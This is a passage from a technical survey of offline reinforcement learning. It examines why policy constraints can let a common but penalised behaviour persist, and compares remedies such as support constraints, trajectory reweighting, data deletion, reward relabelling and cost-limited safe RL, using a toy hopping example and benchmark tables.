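$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[\,|V^{\pi_k} - V^*|\,\big] \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta + \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\ell(\Pi)\Big]$$

Here *δ̄* is the average error in fitting Q, *C*(Π) measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the recorded states, and ℓ(Π) is the largest loss the restriction can cause in a single step. Lowering ε raises *C* and reduces ℓ. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 9,900*Cδ̄* + 100ℓ, so even with *C* at its minimum of 1, an average error of 0.01 allows a loss of 99. The bound describes the trade-off but is too loose to use for choosing the threshold.

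The algorithm, BEAR, can't apply the threshold exactly because it doesn't know μ. Instead, it draws a few actions from the policy and a few from the data, and limits the distance between the two sets, measured by the maximum mean discrepancy. With only four or five actions in each set, this distance depends little on how common each action is, and Kumar and colleagues found in simulations that limiting it then works roughly like a support constraint.

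The approximation would probably fail in the hopping example. Four samples from the data have a 96% chance of including no standing, and when they include none, a policy that always stands looks entirely different from the data.

On data from half-trained policies, BEAR beat both BCQ and unconstrained TD3 by large margins, while BCQ often did about as well as behaviour cloning. Replacing BEAR's sampled distance with a KL divergence worsened the results on this data, even after tuning. These experiments used the tasks' own rewards.

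### A threshold that turns back into a charge

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a generative network to estimate how likely each action is under the behaviour policy. Their method, SPOT, starts from the same threshold as BEAR. Enforcing it would mean one constraint for every state, so SPOT constrains the average over states instead and converts that into a charge:

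$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda \ln \mu(\pi(s)|s)\big]$$

This conversion again penalises actions that are rare in the data. SPOT's policy outputs a single action, so with a penalty *p* on hopping, the choice is between hopping, which scores −*p* + λ ln 0.99, and standing, which scores λ ln 0.01. Standing scores higher only if *p* exceeds λ ln 99, or about 4.6λ, the same threshold as with the KL penalty.

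SPOT also uses TD3+BC's normalisation by default, so making the penalty larger doesn't help. In the long task at γ = 0.99, skipping one hop gains about a hundredth of the average Q. The policy would skip the hop only if λ were below about 0.002.

*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this penalty. Its method, OSC, adds a fixed penalty λ when an action's estimated density is below a threshold and no penalty when it is above. The table compares the rules on the one-decision example and leaves out the division by Q's average size.

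| Rule | Hopping at a penalty of 1 | Penalty needed to halve the hopping or end it |
|---|---|---|
| KL charge, α = 1 | 97.3% | 4.6 |
| SPOT, λ = 1 | 100% | 4.6 |
| OSC, threshold 0.5% | 0% | Any penalty above zero |
| OSC, threshold 5%, λ = 1 | Either action is equally good | 1 |
| Strict support constraint, threshold 5% | 100% | No penalty is enough |

The fourth row shows a side effect of a finite charge. Even when standing is below the threshold, a penalty greater than λ moves the policy to standing. The same would happen with an action that nobody recorded, so OSC can reach a missing alternative when λ is small, but only by relying on a guess at that action's value.

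### When some states vary more than others

Unlike the one-state hopping example, a real dataset has many states, and the behaviour policy may be consistent in some and erratic in others. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives driving as an example. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but drivers merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them dangerous. A policy should copy the drivers closely at the light and depart from most of them on the ramp, but this is difficult with a single constraint strength α.

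They measure the problem by how unevenly a policy has to depart from the data:

$$C_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}} - \sqrt{\frac{D(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

*D*(*s*) is the divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy in state *s*, and μ(*s*) is that state's share of the data. They prove that if this quantity is large, no single α gives an improvement that is both large and reliable.

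They illustrate this with a maze of wide rooms joined by narrow hallways. In the hallways, the recorded agent always moves towards the goal. In the rooms, one of the policies that produced the data moves away from the goal 80% of the time. Agents trained with CQL and AWR failed to reach the goal at every constraint strength tried. Under tight constraints they copied the wandering in the rooms, and under looser ones they ran into the hallway walls.

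Singh and colleagues' method, ReDS, changes where CQL pushes values down. CQL raises the values of recorded actions in proportion to how common they are, so a common but poor action gets a large boost. ReDS trains an additional distribution that seeks out such actions:

$$\rho(a|s) \propto \mu(a|s)\, e^{-A(s,a)/\tau}$$

The advantage, *A* = *Q* − *V*, is how much better an action is than the state's average, and τ is a temperature. ReDS then applies half of the downward push to ρ and half to the current policy. It reached the goal in the maze 80% of the time.

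Under ReDS, a penalty lowers an action's value and also directs more of the downward push at that action. The gain is modest in the hopping example. With α = 1, τ = 1, advantages taken from the raw rewards and a penalty of 1, the policy stands 1.5% of the time under the exactly solvable version of CQL and 2.3% under the same calculation for ReDS. The break-even penalty falls from about 99α to about 49α. ReDS still excludes any action with no recordings.

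Its measured gains are nonetheless substantial where the data vary unevenly. Singh and colleagues recorded new datasets for AntMaze, a D4RL task in which a four-legged robot walks to a goal. In the noisy sets the randomness of the robot's actions differs from region to region, and in the biased sets it favours certain routes. They report these scores:

| Dataset | BEAR | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
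| medium maze, noisy | 0 | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| medium maze, biased | 0 | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| large maze, noisy | 0 | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| large maze, biased | 0 | 50 | 41 | 45 |

The advantage appears on the noisy datasets, which are also more uneven by the researchers' measure. BEAR's scores of zero show that a method described as a support constraint can still fail. However, its settings came from the ordinary D4RL versions of these tasks, so it may have been badly tuned. For every method, the researchers ran three seeds and used the simulator to pick the best checkpoint.

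On a camera-guided robot arm that sorts objects into bins, ReDS raised the success rate from 6.1% to 23.1% on the harder dataset and made no difference on the easier one.

None of this tests a penalised behaviour directly. The only reward in the maze is 1 for reaching the goal, so wandering takes time but never earns a negative reward. As in the hopping example, though, most of the recorded actions in the rooms go against what the reward favours.

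### Sampling the recordings by their return

Another approach leaves the constraint alone and changes the data it refers to. The simplest version keeps only the best trajectories under the stated reward. Singh and colleagues list results in which behaviour cloning on the top tenth of trajectories by return scores 75.9 on Hopper's medium-replay data, compared with 18.1 for cloning everything. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data the scores are 92.9 and 55.2, and in both cases the selection accounts for the whole gain.

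Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, use a softer version. They draw each trajectory for training with a probability that rises exponentially with its return *G*:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{G_i/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{G_j/\eta}}$$

Any offline algorithm can then train on these samples, and its constraint keeps the policy close to the better trajectories. This improved the results of CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on datasets that mix many poor trajectories with a few good ones. A follow-up from the same year, *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, weights individual transitions. Both methods are meant to improve performance on the tasks' own rewards, and neither paper negates those rewards.

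If each hop or stand is a separate one-step trajectory, reweighting with η = 0.1 reduces hopping in the sampled data from 99% to about 0.4%. Training on those samples with α = 1 reduces it further, to about 0.2%. Reweighting makes an outweighed penalty effective without changing α. It also doesn't rely on learned values, because the weights come from recorded returns.

The outcome is different if the stands are scattered through long trajectories. Suppose each trajectory has 1,000 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of being a stand. Most trajectories then contain about 10 stands, and the best of a thousand contains only about 20. A policy that copied only the best one would still hop 98% of the time. Weighting whole trajectories works when the alternative behaviour takes up the whole of some trajectories, as the slower gait does in HalfCheetah's medium-expert data.

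For Hopper, negating the reward would also give the shortest trajectories the highest returns, since they collect the fewest penalties. Reweighting would then give more weight to early falls and counteract the length bias that Li and colleagues describe. Reweighting cannot add a behaviour that none of the trajectories contains. If the environment is random, a high return may also reflect luck, and a lucky trajectory gets as much weight as a skilful one with the same return.

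### Larger rewards

In the example, multiplying the penalty by five makes it outweigh a KL term with α = 1, but TD3+BC's normalisation cancels the multiplication. Yet *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) builds on TD3+BC and reports large gains from multiplying the rewards, which it attributes to how the Q-network extrapolates.

A standard network's output tends to continue in a straight line beyond its training data, so if Q is rising at the edge of the recorded actions, it keeps rising outside them. In Hopper's medium data, the recorded actions have an average size of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible. The actions with the highest values under a learned Q-function average 0.95. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, lowers that average only to 0.94.

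The paper demonstrates its remedy on a small regression problem in which the true value is *c* times the distance from the centre. The network trains only on points within a radius of 0.5. With layer normalisation and *c* = 1, its predictions outside that radius are still too high relative to those inside. At *c* = 100 they drop, because fitting larger differences forces the network to distinguish nearby points more sharply. Raising the value of a recorded action then has less effect on the values of unrecorded ones.

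The full algorithm, PARS, also trains the network to give a very low value to torques 100 to 1,000 times beyond the robot's limits. This makes Q more likely to slope downward away from the data. PARS averages 81.6 on eight AntMaze datasets, compared with 20.5 for TD3+BC, and 77.3 on 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 58.2. PARS also uses four to ten Q-networks and tunes about ten combinations of settings, so reward scaling doesn't account for the whole difference.

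PARS might help when the cloning term outweighs the penalty, because its Q-values decrease beyond the range of recorded actions, which makes it safer to reduce that term. It might even reach some alternatives missing from the data, because the network still interpolates across gaps inside that range. If a robot's recorded torques are strongly positive or strongly negative, the near-zero torques needed for standing lie in such a gap, though their estimated value is still a guess. Both benefits are predictions, because the published scores all use the true reward.

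### From values to a policy

A policy can fail to reflect what its value function has learned about the penalty. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, by Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), found that the choice of method for deriving a policy from the values often matters more than the choice of method for learning them. Weighted cloning, which AWR and IQL use, often did worse than directly maximising Q while penalising distance from the data, as TD3+BC does. The paper also found that policies often failed because they generalised badly to unfamiliar states, which neither choice fully addresses.

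Weighted cloning only copies recorded actions. Direct maximisation can move the policy to an action between or slightly beyond them, which helps if Q is accurate there. The PARS paper cites Park and colleagues on this point and gives the example of two clusters of recorded actions with the best action in the gap between them. A highly flexible cloned policy would assign almost no probability to actions in that gap.

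*AlignIQL* defines the policy implied by a pair of value functions, Q and V, as one whose average Q equals V. In the hopping example, V is −0.977 at IQL's usual τ of 0.7, so the implied policy hops 97.7% of the time. IQL's own weighted cloning doesn't have to satisfy that equality, and with β = 10 it produces a policy that hops only 0.4% of the time from the same values.

So a stronger extraction step can make an outweighed penalty count in the final policy, but it doesn't correct the values of earlier states. The algorithm therefore gives too little credit to an action that leads towards a chance to stand still. Raising τ to 0.99 increases V to −0.5 and halves the implied hopping, but it also makes V depend more on a few high estimates.

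### What looser constraints cost

The standing objection to all these changes is that they bring back extrapolation error, which can be severe. When Kumar and colleagues trained SAC on expert data from HalfCheetah, the learned Q-values became enormous while the policy's actual returns were negative, and adding more data didn't fix the problem.

Support constraints reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that BEAR was numerically unstable on some narrower datasets, where its value estimates diverged from the returns it obtained.

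The scores collected in the PARS paper show the dependence on the data. SAC-N in this table is SAC with many Q-networks. It uses the lowest of their estimates and does not constrain the policy. The hand tasks come from Adroit, a simulated robotic hand.

| Dataset | TD3+BC | SPOT | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 59.3 | 86.0 | 100.3 |
| AntMaze, average of eight | 20.5 | 47.0 | 0.0 |
| Hand opens a door, expert data | 84.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
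| Hand moves a ball, expert data | 107.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

On Hopper, the methods that follow the recorded actions less closely do better. On the hand's expert data, the method that copies closely succeeds and the other two fail completely. A hand has many more joints than a hopper, and an expert's recordings contain few mistakes to learn from. Some of these scores come from the original papers and others from later runs with recommended settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the failure.

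On the hand data, SAC-N loses the recorded behaviour even when trained with the true reward, which favours that behaviour. So an experiment that loosens a constraint to test a penalty's effect also needs a control run with the same loose setting and the true reward.

### A cost with its own limit

Offline safe reinforcement learning records the penalty in a separate column, as a cost *c*, and gives it a limit *L*:

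$$\max_\pi\; V^\pi_r \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_c \le L$$

A common way to solve such a problem is to maximise the reward minus λ times the cost, and to raise λ for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. The experimenter then doesn't have to guess how large the penalty should be. In the hopping example with a KL charge of α = 1, suppose that each hop has a cost of 1 and that the limit allows hopping 10% of the time. If λ starts at 1, the penalty is outweighed at first, but λ then rises until 99*e*^(−λ) = 1/9, at λ = ln 891, or about 6.8.

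TD3+BC's normalisation would stop this from working in the long task if the algorithm only subtracted the cost from the reward, so the cost would need its own term in the policy update.

The data have to contain both violations and compliance. If no violations are recorded, every cost in the dataset is zero, so the learned cost function is zero everywhere and every policy appears to meet the limit. A policy confined to the data can't meet the limit if the data contain no compliance. For example, if every recorded action is a hop, the policy has a cost of 1 per step at every λ, and λ rises forever. Both kinds of example also have to occur in comparable situations. For instance, recordings of a robot standing at the start don't show how to stop once it is moving fast.

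Three well-known methods deal with these requirements differently. CPQ (2021) assigns a high cost to actions unlike those in the data and stops counting future reward that comes through actions it estimates to be unsafe. COptiDICE (2022) estimates the ratio between how often the best permitted policy would visit each state-action pair and how often the pair appears in the data, then clones the data with those ratios as weights, so it has no ratio for pairs that were never recorded. The constrained decision transformer (2023) takes a target cost as well as a target return, so a user can change the limit after training, but it still needs examples of low-cost behaviour to learn from.

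All three methods can in principle correct for a penalty that other rewards outweigh. If the data contains no alternative behaviour, though, none of them has a basis for learning one, and CPQ discourages it by assigning a high cost to unfamiliar actions.

To compare such methods, Liu and colleagues published *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* in 2023, with recordings that span high and low costs. Their results on SafetyGymnasium showed that staying within a cost limit is difficult even for specialised algorithms. One reason is that the cost also has to be estimated from fixed data. An algorithm that looks for low-cost actions will tend to choose those whose cost it has underestimated, just as Q-learning tends to choose actions whose reward it has overestimated. These benchmarks come closer than most studies to testing a penalised behaviour, but they usually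 mix safe and unsafe recordings, so they don't test a behaviour that fills nearly the whole dataset.

Where nobody has recorded a cost, it may be possible to infer one. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, learn from people who have different goals but agree on what is unsafe. The obvious method is to fit one reward *r̂* to everyone's preferences and mix it with the reward for a new task:

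$$r' = (1-\omega)\,r_{\text{new}} + \omega\,\hat r$$

Lin and Brown prove that everyone will prefer a safe trajectory to an unsafe one if the penalty for each unsafe step is more than twice the number of steps times the largest per-step reward. The penalty for one unsafe step then outweighs any possible difference in the rest of the reward. For 1,000 steps with rewards of up to 1, the penalty has to exceed 2,000. With unlimited preference data, the fitted reward also ranks safe trajectories above unsafe ones.

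Mixing the two rewards still works poorly, because the result is very sensitive to ω and because the fitted reward *r̂* reflects the goals of whoever supplied the most data. In a HalfCheetah test, people who preferred running forward supplied ten times as much data as the others. The fitted reward was correctly higher for safe trajectories than for unsafe ones, but it was too high for running forward.

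Lin and Brown turn the preferences into a set of safe skills and let a higher-level policy choose among them using only the task reward. This deliberately uses the mechanism that protects the hopper's behaviour, since the reward can select only from what is available. In their tests, the method produced much less unsafe behaviour than training on the task reward alone. It has no cost limit, and some of the experiments use new trials, so it is only indirect evidence about fixed recordings.

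### Following a requested style

A request such as "move slowly" can conflict with both the task reward and most of the behaviour in the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment* (Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier, 2026) trains policies that take such a request as an input. Short programs label each stretch of a recording, for example as slow or fast, and the policy earns a style reward for steps that carry the requested label.

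The recordings don't show every style in every situation. For example, none shows a robot running fast from a lying position. The SCIQL method therefore trains its style values on every combination of recorded step and requested style, including combinations that never occurred. Standing up then gains value when speed is requested, because other recordings lead from standing to running. This addresses cases where the wanted behaviour is missing from the current state but can be reached by joining recorded steps.

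To combine style and task, SCIQL computes a separate advantage for each and uses the style advantage as a gate on the task advantage:

$$\xi = A_{\text{style}} + \sigma(A_{\text{style}})\,A_{\text{task}}$$

The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For example, an action that fits the style but hurts the task might have a style advantage of 1 and a task advantage of −2, while an action that violates the style but helps the task might have −3 and 2. Adding the two advantages gives −1 for both actions. The gated score is about −0.46 for the first and −2.9 for the second, because σ multiplies the second action's task advantage by only about 0.05.

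SCIQL still trains its policy by weighted cloning, so how often an action appears in the data still affects the result. If the second action is 99 times as common as the first, a weight of *e*^(βξ) favours the first only when β exceeds about 1.9. When β is lower, the policy can favour the common action over the requested style.

Petitbois and colleagues measured the share of steps that matched the requested style, averaged over all the styles and five seeds:

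| Dataset | Plain cloning | Cloning with the style as input | SCIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, one policy per trajectory | 30.0% | 51.2% | 78.0% |
| HalfCheetah, policy changes midway | 30.0% | 52.0% | 78.9% |
| Humanoid, starting upright | 50.0% | 89.1% | 99.6% |
| Humanoid, starting on the ground | 33.3% | 47.1% | 83.5% |

Adding the task reward through the gate raised returns and preserved the match with the requested style on nearly every dataset. The match declined only on a HalfCheetah dataset cut into short pieces. Giving the task priority over the style raised returns further but lowered the match, so the two objectives conflicted.

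These are the most direct results here on making an offline policy do something that its task reward disfavours. But the recordings came from policies that the experimenters had deliberately made diverse, so the data contained many examples of the requested styles. The experiments don't show whether a request for slow movement would work if 99% of the steps in the dataset were fast.

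## 2022 to 2026: changing the data and the tests

Petitbois and colleagues could produce slow or fast running on request because their recordings contained plenty of both. Most datasets lack that variety because the people who recorded them were usually trying to do one task. Without a new algorithm, an experimenter can still change the data by recording more kinds of behaviour, deleting the unwanted kind or changing the reward labels.

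### Recordings made without a task

In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) collected their recordings without any reward. An exploration program controlled a simulated robot for a million steps, and they stored only the states, actions and next states. They then computed a reward for every stored step and trained a policy offline on the result, a procedure they call ExORL. One set of recordings can serve many tasks because only the rewards in the data change.

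The study compared nine exploration programs for collecting data. One chose actions at random, three looked for transitions that a learned model predicted badly, two tried to cover as many states as possible, and three learned sets of distinct skills. Five algorithms then learned from the data: behaviour cloning, TD3+BC, CQL, a filtered form of cloning called CRR, and plain TD3, which has no protection against extrapolation error.

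Plain TD3 usually did best. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data leave the algorithm fewer values to guess, as HalfCheetah's random data probably did for SAC. Offline training on a single dataset, relabelled for each task, nearly taught a two-legged robot called Walker to stand and walk, and made some progress on running.

Their most relevant test for a penalised behaviour uses Cheetah, a simulated runner much like HalfCheetah. They recorded everything a TD3 agent did while it learned to run forward, then relabelled the recordings with a reward for running backward, which is similar to HalfCheetah's negated reward. Agents trained on the relabelled data ran backward poorly, and adding an exploration bonus during data collection didn't fix this. Purely exploratory data worked for learning to run in both directions.

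Yarats and colleagues kept the dataset at a million steps and replaced some of the task recordings with exploratory ones. TD3 did nearly as well on the new tasks with 25% exploratory data as with 100%. TD3+BC and behaviour cloning benefited much less from the mixture.

The hopping example suggests why. Suppose a quarter of the data comes from recordings in which the agent hops half the time and stands half the time. Standing rises from 1% of the data to about 13%, and the break-even penalty under a KL charge falls from 4.6α to 1.9α. With α = 1 and a penalty of 1, the policy still hops 71% of the time, because hopping is more common in the data. Without the charge, the policy would stand, provided the algorithm's value estimates were accurate.

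The break-even penalty would be almost the same if the original recordings contained no examples of standing. New data can therefore introduce an alternative missing from the recordings, as well as add examples of a rare one.

### How much breadth to add

Exploration can also fill a limited dataset with unhelpful data. For a simulated arm called Jaco, random actions gave better data than any of the eight more elaborate programs, which moved the arm to useless positions outside its workspace. On Cheetah, agents trained on exploratory data never came close to the best possible forward running, probably because the programs rarely reached high speeds.

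*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied the same trade-off with DreamerV3, which learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model, without MOPO's penalty for uncertainty. On 31 simulated tasks, one agent learned online, and a second trained on the first agent's complete recordings without acting. The second agent usually did worse. In a maze, it failed even though its data included the first agent's successful runs. The places on its final path appeared in the data a median of about 55 times, compared with 650 for those on the online agent's path.

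When Chen and colleagues used only the second half of the online agent's recordings, as a stand-in for expert demonstrations, the offline agent's performance fell further. The policy faced no penalty for uncertainty, so it exploited errors in the model and then reached states that the model predicted badly. Narrow data can make a pessimistic algorithm such as ATAC insensitive to its reward, but an algorithm without pessimism may follow rewards that exist only in its model.

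Purely exploratory data helped on many tasks but hurt on hard ones, such as making a four-legged robot run using camera images. Much of that data had nothing to do with the task. Chen and colleagues therefore also collected data with a mixed reward:

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{expl}}\,r_{\text{disagree}}, \qquad w_{\text{task}} + w_{\text{expl}} = 1$$

Here *r*<sub>disagree</sub> measures how much the predictions of several learned models differ, so it rewards visits to unfamiliar states. On the four-legged task, equal weights produced better data for the offline agent than the task reward alone, but the best weights varied by task. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who records expert demonstrations also record some exploration. Most of their results are averages over only three seeds.

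A mixed reward, which adds an exploration bonus to a task reward, concentrates exploration around that task. This suits later training on the same task, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but works less well when the reward is reversed, because the useful behaviour may lie far from the original task. Data collected with a mixed reward failed in this way in the Cheetah test. Adding separate, purely exploratory recordings worked better.

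Both studies trained their policies with the correct reward. Varied data also make a policy more sensitive to a wrong reward, as Li and colleagues concluded from D4RL's replay datasets. When ATAC is trained on Walker2d with falls deleted in every run, negating the reward lowers its score from 86.4 to 72.7 on the medium data and from 80.2 to 42.3 on the more varied medium-replay data.

This sensitivity is useful when a penalty is meant to change behaviour, provided that the penalty is right. If the experimenter gives it the wrong sign, an agent trained on broad data will follow the mistaken penalty too. Someone with only a rough guess at the reward may do better with narrow recordings from a competent operator.

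### Deleting the penalised steps

Li and colleagues deliberately narrowed the data by deleting every step marked unsafe from the Safety-Gymnasium recordings before training ATAC and PSPI. The recordings come from tasks in which a simulated point robot or car has to press buttons, drive in circles, reach goals or push an object, at two levels of difficulty.

The table gives each policy's cost as a multiple of the limit, with the easier level first. The limit is a total cost of 34.29, the harmonic mean of the three limits (20, 40 and 80) at which the benchmark tests specialised algorithms. The last column gives the best specialised algorithm for each dataset.

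| Task | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, buttons | 0.82, 0.89 | 1.04, 1.29 | 1.35, 1.51 |
| Point, circle | 2.79, 4.45 | 2.39, 2.84 | 0.69, 1.05 |
| Point, goal | 0.94, 2.30 | 0.90, 2.55 | 0.98, 1.31 |
| Point, push | 0.51, 0.68 | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.86, 0.99 |
| Car, buttons | 1.25, 1.22 | 1.11, 1.04 | 1.60, 1.58 |
| Car, circle | 5.51, 5.96 | 5.92, 5.99 | 1.73, 2.53 |
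| Car, goal | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.78, 1.05 | 0.78, 0.91 |
| Car, push | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.81 | 0.40, 1.07 |

On the circle tasks, costs ranged from 2.4 to 6 times the limit. Most violations on the other tasks were small, and neither algorithm exceeded 1.3 times the limit except on the harder point-goal task. Low cost sometimes came with low reward. ATAC's normalised reward was 0.18 on the easier point-push task, compared with 0.33 for the specialised algorithm, and was slightly negative on both car-button datasets.

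The results don't show how much of the safety came from deleting data. Li and colleagues count 384 training runs for this experiment, which is exactly two algorithms on 16 filtered datasets with four settings and three seeds. That leaves no runs of the same algorithms on unfiltered data for comparison. The researchers also used the simulator to choose the settings, picking the safe policy with the highest reward or, if no policy was safe, the one with the lowest cost.

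In theory, deletion works where relabelling fails because a new reward only re-ranks the policies that stay within the data, whereas deletion changes which policies can do so. If an experimenter deletes every hop from the hopping example, the remaining data contain only standing, and the KL penalty that favoured hopping now favours standing. This result doesn't depend on the size of the reward penalty, so TD3+BC's normalisation can't undo it.

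Deleting the unwanted behaviour only works if the remaining data contain a better one. Deleting all forward running from HalfCheetah's medium data would leave very little to learn from, whereas deleting the expert half of the medium-expert data would leave the slower gait.

The steps left in the data must also form behaviour that can continue. Suppose a car drives quickly towards a forbidden zone. The approach carries no cost, so it stays in the data, and the recording stops at the edge of the zone. A pessimistic algorithm can avoid the zone by turning earlier, but only if the data contain such a turn and the algorithm assigns a low enough value to situations the data don't cover.

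With the discount factor and lowest permitted value from these runs (0.99 and −200), the unknown may not look bad enough. Suppose that a fast route earns 1 per step until it reaches the deleted stretch after *T* steps, while a safe route earns 0.2 per step forever. The safe route is worth 20, and the fast one is worth

$$100\,(1-0.99^{T}) - 200\times 0.99^{T} = 100 - 300\times 0.99^{T}$$

The fast route has the higher value if the deleted stretch is at least 132 steps away. Once the car is closer than that, turning away is better, but by then the car may be going too fast to turn, or the data may contain no turn from that point.

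Deletion can also make recovery harder. If every step inside the zone carries a cost, deleting those steps removes the recordings of cars driving out, so a policy that enters the zone by mistake has no data on how to leave. Either problem could have contributed to the failures on the circle tasks, but the experiment doesn't separate them from the other explanations. Algorithms with an explicit cost limit keep the steps that carry a cost, so they can at least learn from the recoveries.

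### Giving unlabelled steps the lowest reward

Teams often have a few recordings with rewards and many more without. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) shift the task's rewards so that the lowest is zero, then give every unlabelled step a reward of zero. They report that this can work better than filling in the missing rewards with a learned reward model.

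Suppose that a fraction *f* of the recordings of a state-action pair carry the true reward *r* and the others carry zero. The average label is then

$$\bar r(s,a) = f(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

The error is (1 − *f*)*r*, so it is small if most recordings have labels or if the true reward is close to the minimum. Yu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the learned policy's return in which this error appears as a bias:

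$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big[d^{\mu}(s,a) - d^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

Here *d*<sup>μ</sup> and *d*<sup>π</sup> are the shares of time that the behaviour policy and the learned policy spend on each pair. The bias is large when the learned policy avoids actions that are common in the data and truly rewarding but mostly unlabelled.

If the labelled steps are a random sample of the data, *f* is the same everywhere, so the false zeros shrink every reward by the same factor and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The shrinkage can still change the policy learned by an algorithm with a fixed constraint. In the hopping example, the rewards can be shifted so that hopping earns 0 and standing earns 1. With α = 0.1 and every step labelled, the policy hops 0.4% of the time. If only a tenth of the steps have labels, standing earns an average of 0.1, and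 the policy hops 97.3% of the time. TD3+BC's normalisation would cancel the shrinkage.

The method also suits low-quality unlabelled data, because giving that data the lowest reward is then nearly correct. A dataset full of a penalised behaviour, with a few labelled recordings of a better one, could fit this description. But the better behaviour is still at a disadvantage because it is rare, even when the rewards are correct. If 99% of steps are unlabelled hopping and 1% are labelled standing, every step gets the correct reward, but with a KL penalty at α = 1 the policy still hops 97.3% of the time.

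Good unlabelled data can help for a different reason. Adding it improves the average behaviour in the dataset, and the constraint pulls the learned policy towards that average, so the improvement comes from the recorded behaviour rather than its labels. The same effect helped the hopper that kept hopping with every reward set to zero.

In long tasks, adding a very large amount of unlabelled data can also reduce the sampling error by more than it increases the reward bias. The effective length of a task is *H* = 1/(1 − γ). In Yu and colleagues' bound, the sampling error grows with *H*² and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, while the reward bias grows only with *H*. Multiplying the data by *H*², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, therefore removes one factor of *H* from the sampling error.

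The method undervalues good behaviour relative to mediocre behaviour when the good behaviour has fewer labels. Suppose standing earns 2, hopping earns 1 and falling earns 0. If every hop has a label but only a tenth of the stands do, and missing labels count as 0, the average reward in the data is 1 for hopping and 0.2 for standing. An algorithm that followed these rewards perfectly would hop. Standing would have the higher average only if more than half of the stands had labels.

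Yu and colleagues keep the zero labels on the unlabelled steps but give more weight to steps with high value under a conservative Q-function. In their analysis, this reduces both the reward bias and the distribution shift, but it also makes the effective dataset smaller. They don't expect plain zero labelling to do well when the unlabelled set is not much larger than the labelled one, because the extra data then reduce the sampling error too little to make up for the bias.

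Labelling a step zero, instead of deleting it, keeps it inside the data support. The policy can still take that step to reach a better state, which helps it recover from mistakes. The policy can also keep taking the step if the constraint outweighs the difference in reward.

### Scoring a dataset's bias

Before changing a dataset, it helps to know whether the reward matters there at all. Written as a formula, Li and colleagues' estimate of positive data bias is

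$$\text{bias score} = \frac{J^*}{\max\big\{J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}},\, J_{\text{random}},\, J_{\text{negated}}),\; 0\big\}}$$

Here *J*\* is the best achievable return, and the others are the true returns after training on each wrong reward. On Hopper's medium data, ATAC's lowest normalised score with a wrong reward is 91.5. Taking *J*\* = 100 gives 100/8.5, or about 11.8. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the lowest score is 41.0, which gives 100/59, or about 1.7. If the true return is at least *J*\* with all three wrong rewards, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, as it is for ATAC on Hopper's expert data.

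The same Hopper medium data give a score of 8.6 with PSPI, 2.7 with the decision transformer, 2.1 with IQL and 1.6 with CQL. The score also depends on the choice of *J*\* when the policies' returns are close to it. ATAC reaches 111 on Hopper's expert data, and using 111 as *J*\* would lower the medium dataset's score from 11.8 to 5.7.

Computing the score also requires test runs to measure the true returns, and someone with only recorded data can't do those runs. Li and colleagues suggest looking for a way to estimate the bias without running offline RL.

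A further problem is that a low score doesn't mean the policy responds to its reward. A policy that does badly under every reward, including the true one, also gives a low score. For the question of ignored penalties, a more direct measure is the difference between training with the true reward and training with the negated one:

$$\Delta = J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{negated}}$$

Both returns use the true reward. If an algorithm ignores the sign of its reward, it learns the same policy both times and Δ is zero. For the plain returns from Li and colleagues' HalfCheetah runs, Δ is also the sum of the two policies' returns, each measured with the reward that policy trained on, because negating the reward changes only the sign of a policy's return.

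The table compares the two measures, using Li and colleagues' normalised scores. The Hopper row uses the true-reward run with falls deleted, so that only the reward differs.

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward | Negated reward | Bias score | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random, ATAC | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah random, CQL | 30.7 | −5.4 | 0.9 | 36.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium, ATAC | 51.2 | 41.4 | 1.7 | 9.8 |
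| HalfCheetah medium-expert, ATAC | 91.5 | 41.0 | 1.7 | 50.5 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, decision transformer | 78.8 | 78.3 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
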